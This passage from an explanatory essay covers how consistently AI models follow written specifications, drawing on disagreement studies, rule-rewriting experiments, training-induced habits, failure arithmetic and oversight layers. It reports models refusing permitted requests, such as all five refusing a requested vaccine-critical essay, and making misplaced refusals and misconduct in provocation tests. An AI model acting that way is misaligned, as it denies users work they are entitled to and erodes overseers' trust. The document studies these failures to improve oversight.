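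This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and the analysis focused on a varied subset of 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favoring it, and the researchers used this scale to score every answer on both values. Their measure of disagreement is

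D = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across models. They counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A group of models reaches 1.5 if, for example, half of its answers score 2 and the other half score 5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement among most of the models.

The team then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole specification and labeled every answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if most of them labeled it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column below covers 1,000 scenarios.

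| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement, all twelve models | High disagreement, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Disagreement therefore predicts violations. Some increase in the middle row is unsurprising, because a wider range of answers is more likely to include a bad one. The last row is more informative. If the five answers in the last column had failed independently, at a rate that left 17.9% of scenarios without a failure, all five would have failed in only about 0.2% of scenarios. They actually did so in 5.1%. Joint failures rose from 0.7% in the scenarios with low disagreement to 9.7% in those with high disagreement.

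Zhang and colleagues attribute many joint failures to contradictions in the specification. For some requests for risky information, answering breaks a safety principle, while refusing breaks the principle of assuming good intentions. Shared habits from training could also make all the models fail together. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers count as a violation because the specification calls for presenting views from across the spectrum. Models can therefore behave consistently and still depart from the specification.

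In 17.9% of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, all five answers passed as compliant with the specification. For example, when a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, some models only refused, while others offered safer ways to protect oneself. The specification allowed both responses without indicating which was better.

The evaluators themselves often disagreed. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of evaluators gave the same verdict 72.3% of the time on average. If each had flagged answers at random at their average rate of 40%, they would have agreed 52% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore

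κ = (0.723 − 0.520) / (1 − 0.520) = 0.42

Many of the disputes concerned what a principle covers. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The evaluator o3 passed the response to this request because it contained nothing false, while Claude failed it on the grounds that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. A specification could settle that dispute by stating whether deliberate omission counts as inaccuracy.

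Models can disagree because of steady differences between them, even if each model gives the same answer on every run. Zhang and colleagues scored one answer per model for each scenario, so they could not separate these differences from variance between runs. Their scenarios are good candidates for testing run-to-run variance, but that would require repeated answers from each model.

### Rewriting rules so that readers agree

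If different readings of a rule cause inconsistency, a developer can rewrite the rule until the readings agree. He et al. tried this with 56 rules adapted from an earlier Claude constitution. Five open models first judged whether answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. With five judges, this takes little dissent from each one. If each judge independently departs from a common verdict 13% of the time, all five agree in only about half of the cases.

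American courts use established principles to interpret unclear laws. The researchers turned twelve of these principles into reading instructions, such as reading a rule narrowly or in light of its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the judges generally disagreed most when they had no reading instruction. The best instruction varied from rule to rule, so adding a single instruction to a whole specification might not help much.

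To rewrite rules, the team had one model judge each conversation under all twelve reading instructions. It measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ P(y) · log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of readings that reach verdict y. For a yes-or-no verdict, H is 0 when all readings agree, 0.41 when one of the twelve dissents, and 1 when they split evenly. A smaller model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected those that lowered the entropy. The table gives averages over 5,000 conversations that played no part in the rewriting.

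| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | Discourage and oppose them | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and related rights | Respect them | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | Respect it | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
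| Threats to humanity | Minimize them | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | Minimize them | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Small revisions nearly eliminated the disagreement, and most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions replace a requirement to do something with a ban. Readers could dispute whether a bread recipe meets the original rule, since it does not oppose torture, but it clearly meets the revised rule. The test used everyday conversations, so much of the improvement probably came from cases like this, where the rule is irrelevant, and the hard cases may be no clearer than before.

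Entropy also cannot show whether the readings agree on the verdict the author wanted, and He et al. acknowledge that their method does not guarantee this. The method makes readings more consistent (reliability, in survey terms), but the author still has to check that they match the intended verdict (validity).

### Habits that training adds

Even a clear instruction may conflict with a habit the model learned in training. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied habits that developers never intended to teach. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The model evidently got the sum right, but something about the form of the question led it to call the equation incorrect.

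The researchers asked Haiku a similar question in 60 wordings, 20 times each. It never answered "no" to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" but always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" For 49 of the 60 wordings, all 20 runs agreed. Its answers therefore varied little between runs of the same wording but a great deal between wordings.

To find such failures, they built a program that writes requests, scores the answers and combines features of the requests that caused the most trouble. It found misplaced refusals, contradictions or other failures in every model tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. They then took 45 of the most effective requests from each search, reworded each one in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. Failure rates were generally in the tens of percent and fell only slightly with rewording. The program had selected these requests because they caused failures,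 so ordinary users would see far fewer.

Tülu 3 is an open model with published training data, so researchers could trace some of its behaviors to their source. About 250 of its training examples corrected questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true premises too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Retraining the model without those examples, or with added questions that had true premises, reduced the error.

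A system prompt can suppress such habits without removing them. When the team repeated its searches on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts in place, failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce, but some remained. The prompts may have helped because they describe the intended behavior in detail, but the added text alone may also have helped. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true facts when the conversation already contained other exchanges, even if those exchanges were examples of the unwanted rejections. An author who sees behavior improve after adding a paragraph therefore cannot assume that the model is following it.

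### Firm rules or explained principles

Developers disagree about how much a specification should rely on firm rules versus principles with reasons. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution favors good judgment applied in context over clear rules and decision procedures. OpenAI puts more weight on explicit rules, although both companies use a mixture.

OpenAI favors specific rules partly because an assistant rarely has full information about a user's situation or how its answer will be used. A specific rule replaces many separate judgments, which should reduce variation across similar prompts. Published rules also let outsiders tell whether surprising behavior is a mistake or intended. OpenAI thinks even more intelligent models would need rules, because people disagree about values and intelligence alone does not settle the trade-offs. An instruction only to "be helpful and safe" would leave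 the limits to the model's judgment.

Anthropic accepts that rules can make conduct more predictable, transparent and testable, but objects that they can work badly in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly. It therefore explains its reasons so that the model can apply them to new cases, and keeps absolute rules for a few especially dangerous kinds of behavior.

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle because it can catch fire, and a customer asks for a refund on day 40. Given only a 30-day refund rule, the shop's assistant will consistently refuse, which the owner would regret. If the prompt also explains that the limit exists so the shop doesn't have to take back used goods it can't resell, the assistant may treat the recall differently. But it may do so in one run and not in the next, or start making exceptions for customers who are merely late.

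OpenAI's specification combines the two approaches. Users and developers cannot override its hard rules, which mostly prohibit serious harm. A larger set of defaults applies until someone asks for something else. For cases the rules don't settle, the document lists considerations to weigh and gives borderline examples of good and bad answers.

*SIGMA* provides the most direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on answers written under different versions of a specification. One explained the values behind its principles, one divided the principles into more specific rules, and one kept only their titles. The versions with explanations and with specific rules performed about equally well on tests of harmful behavior and usefulness, while the titles alone reduced misconduct less. Detail of some kind seems to matter, but the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer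 explanations to rules.

That result has limits. The training dilemmas came from the explained version, which may have favored it. Small differences on the main test also mean little, because the misconduct rate varied between 1.1% and 3.8% as the researchers increased the training data from two attempts per scenario to eight. Most importantly, they measured how often the model misbehaved, not how often repeated runs agreed. OpenAI's argument that rules reduce variation is plausible and fits the finding that detailed definitions make models agree more often, but this experiment did not test it.

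### The arithmetic of rare failures

A model can follow a specification in nearly every run and still break it many times over a large number of runs. The formula pⁿ, which gave the chance of following every rule in a list, also gives the chance that n independent runs are all correct. If each run has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 100 runs are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

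| Success in one run | All of 100 runs | All of 1,000 runs | All of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At the 3.8% misconduct rate in the *SIGMA* test, a model would have only a 2% chance of completing 100 runs without misconduct. The test's situations are designed to provoke misconduct, so this rate does not apply to everyday use. Still, a large reduction in the average misconduct rate can fall well short of guaranteeing good conduct.

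Failures may also cluster on particular cases, as they did for one of the two assistants with a 90% success rate. If an assistant always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest, it still has a 37% chance of serving all 100 customers correctly when their requests are chosen at random. If all 100 customers make the same randomly chosen request, that chance rises to 99%, but there is a 1% chance that the assistant fails every customer.

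Testing can rule out common failures much more easily than rare ones. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. After 100 runs without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, on cases that resemble real use.

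### What to leave to training, software and people

Instructions can make clear what their author wants by setting a time limit, defining a term, stating an exception or specifying which of two rules applies when they conflict. This clarity gives testers something to check and removes any instability caused by competing interpretations. It does not guarantee that a model will follow the instructions in every run, even when they label which rule takes priority.

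If a model persistently departs from a clear instruction, the cause may lie in its training. The shop's owner can try another wording or model and report the problem, but only someone who can train the model can change the underlying tendency. Developers also need the specification for training, because they must decide what counts as correct before they can write good training examples or grade answers.

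Occasional failures call for checks outside the model. If a check catches 90% of wrong decisions, a failure rate of 1% falls to 0.1%, and the chance of 100 correct outcomes in a row rises from 37% to 90%. A second copy of the model is a poor check if it makes the same mistakes. If it also reads "delivery" as "dispatch", it will approve the same wrong refund decisions. Ordinary software is better for exact rules because it can block a late refund every time. Vague rules are harder to check. The three evaluators that read OpenAI's specification agreed only moderately, so the result of checking a vague principle depends partly on how the checking model interprets it.

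OpenAI likewise treats the Model Spec as one of several layers, alongside monitoring and usage policy enforcement. For agents that act on their own, the specification favors reversible steps and actions proportionate to the goal. A shop could apply the same idea by letting its assistant approve small refunds but hold large ones for an employee to review.

Some decisions, such as the one about the recalled kettle, should go to a person because no rule covers them yet. An employee can decide the case, and the owner can add a sentence about recalls so that the assistant can handle similar requests. People can review only a limited number of requests. If the shop receives 10,000 a month and sends 2% of them to a person, someone has to read 200. Reviewing only those will miss the wrong refunds that the assistant grants without referring them to anyone, so the owner also needs to check a random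 sample of the decisions the assistant made itself.
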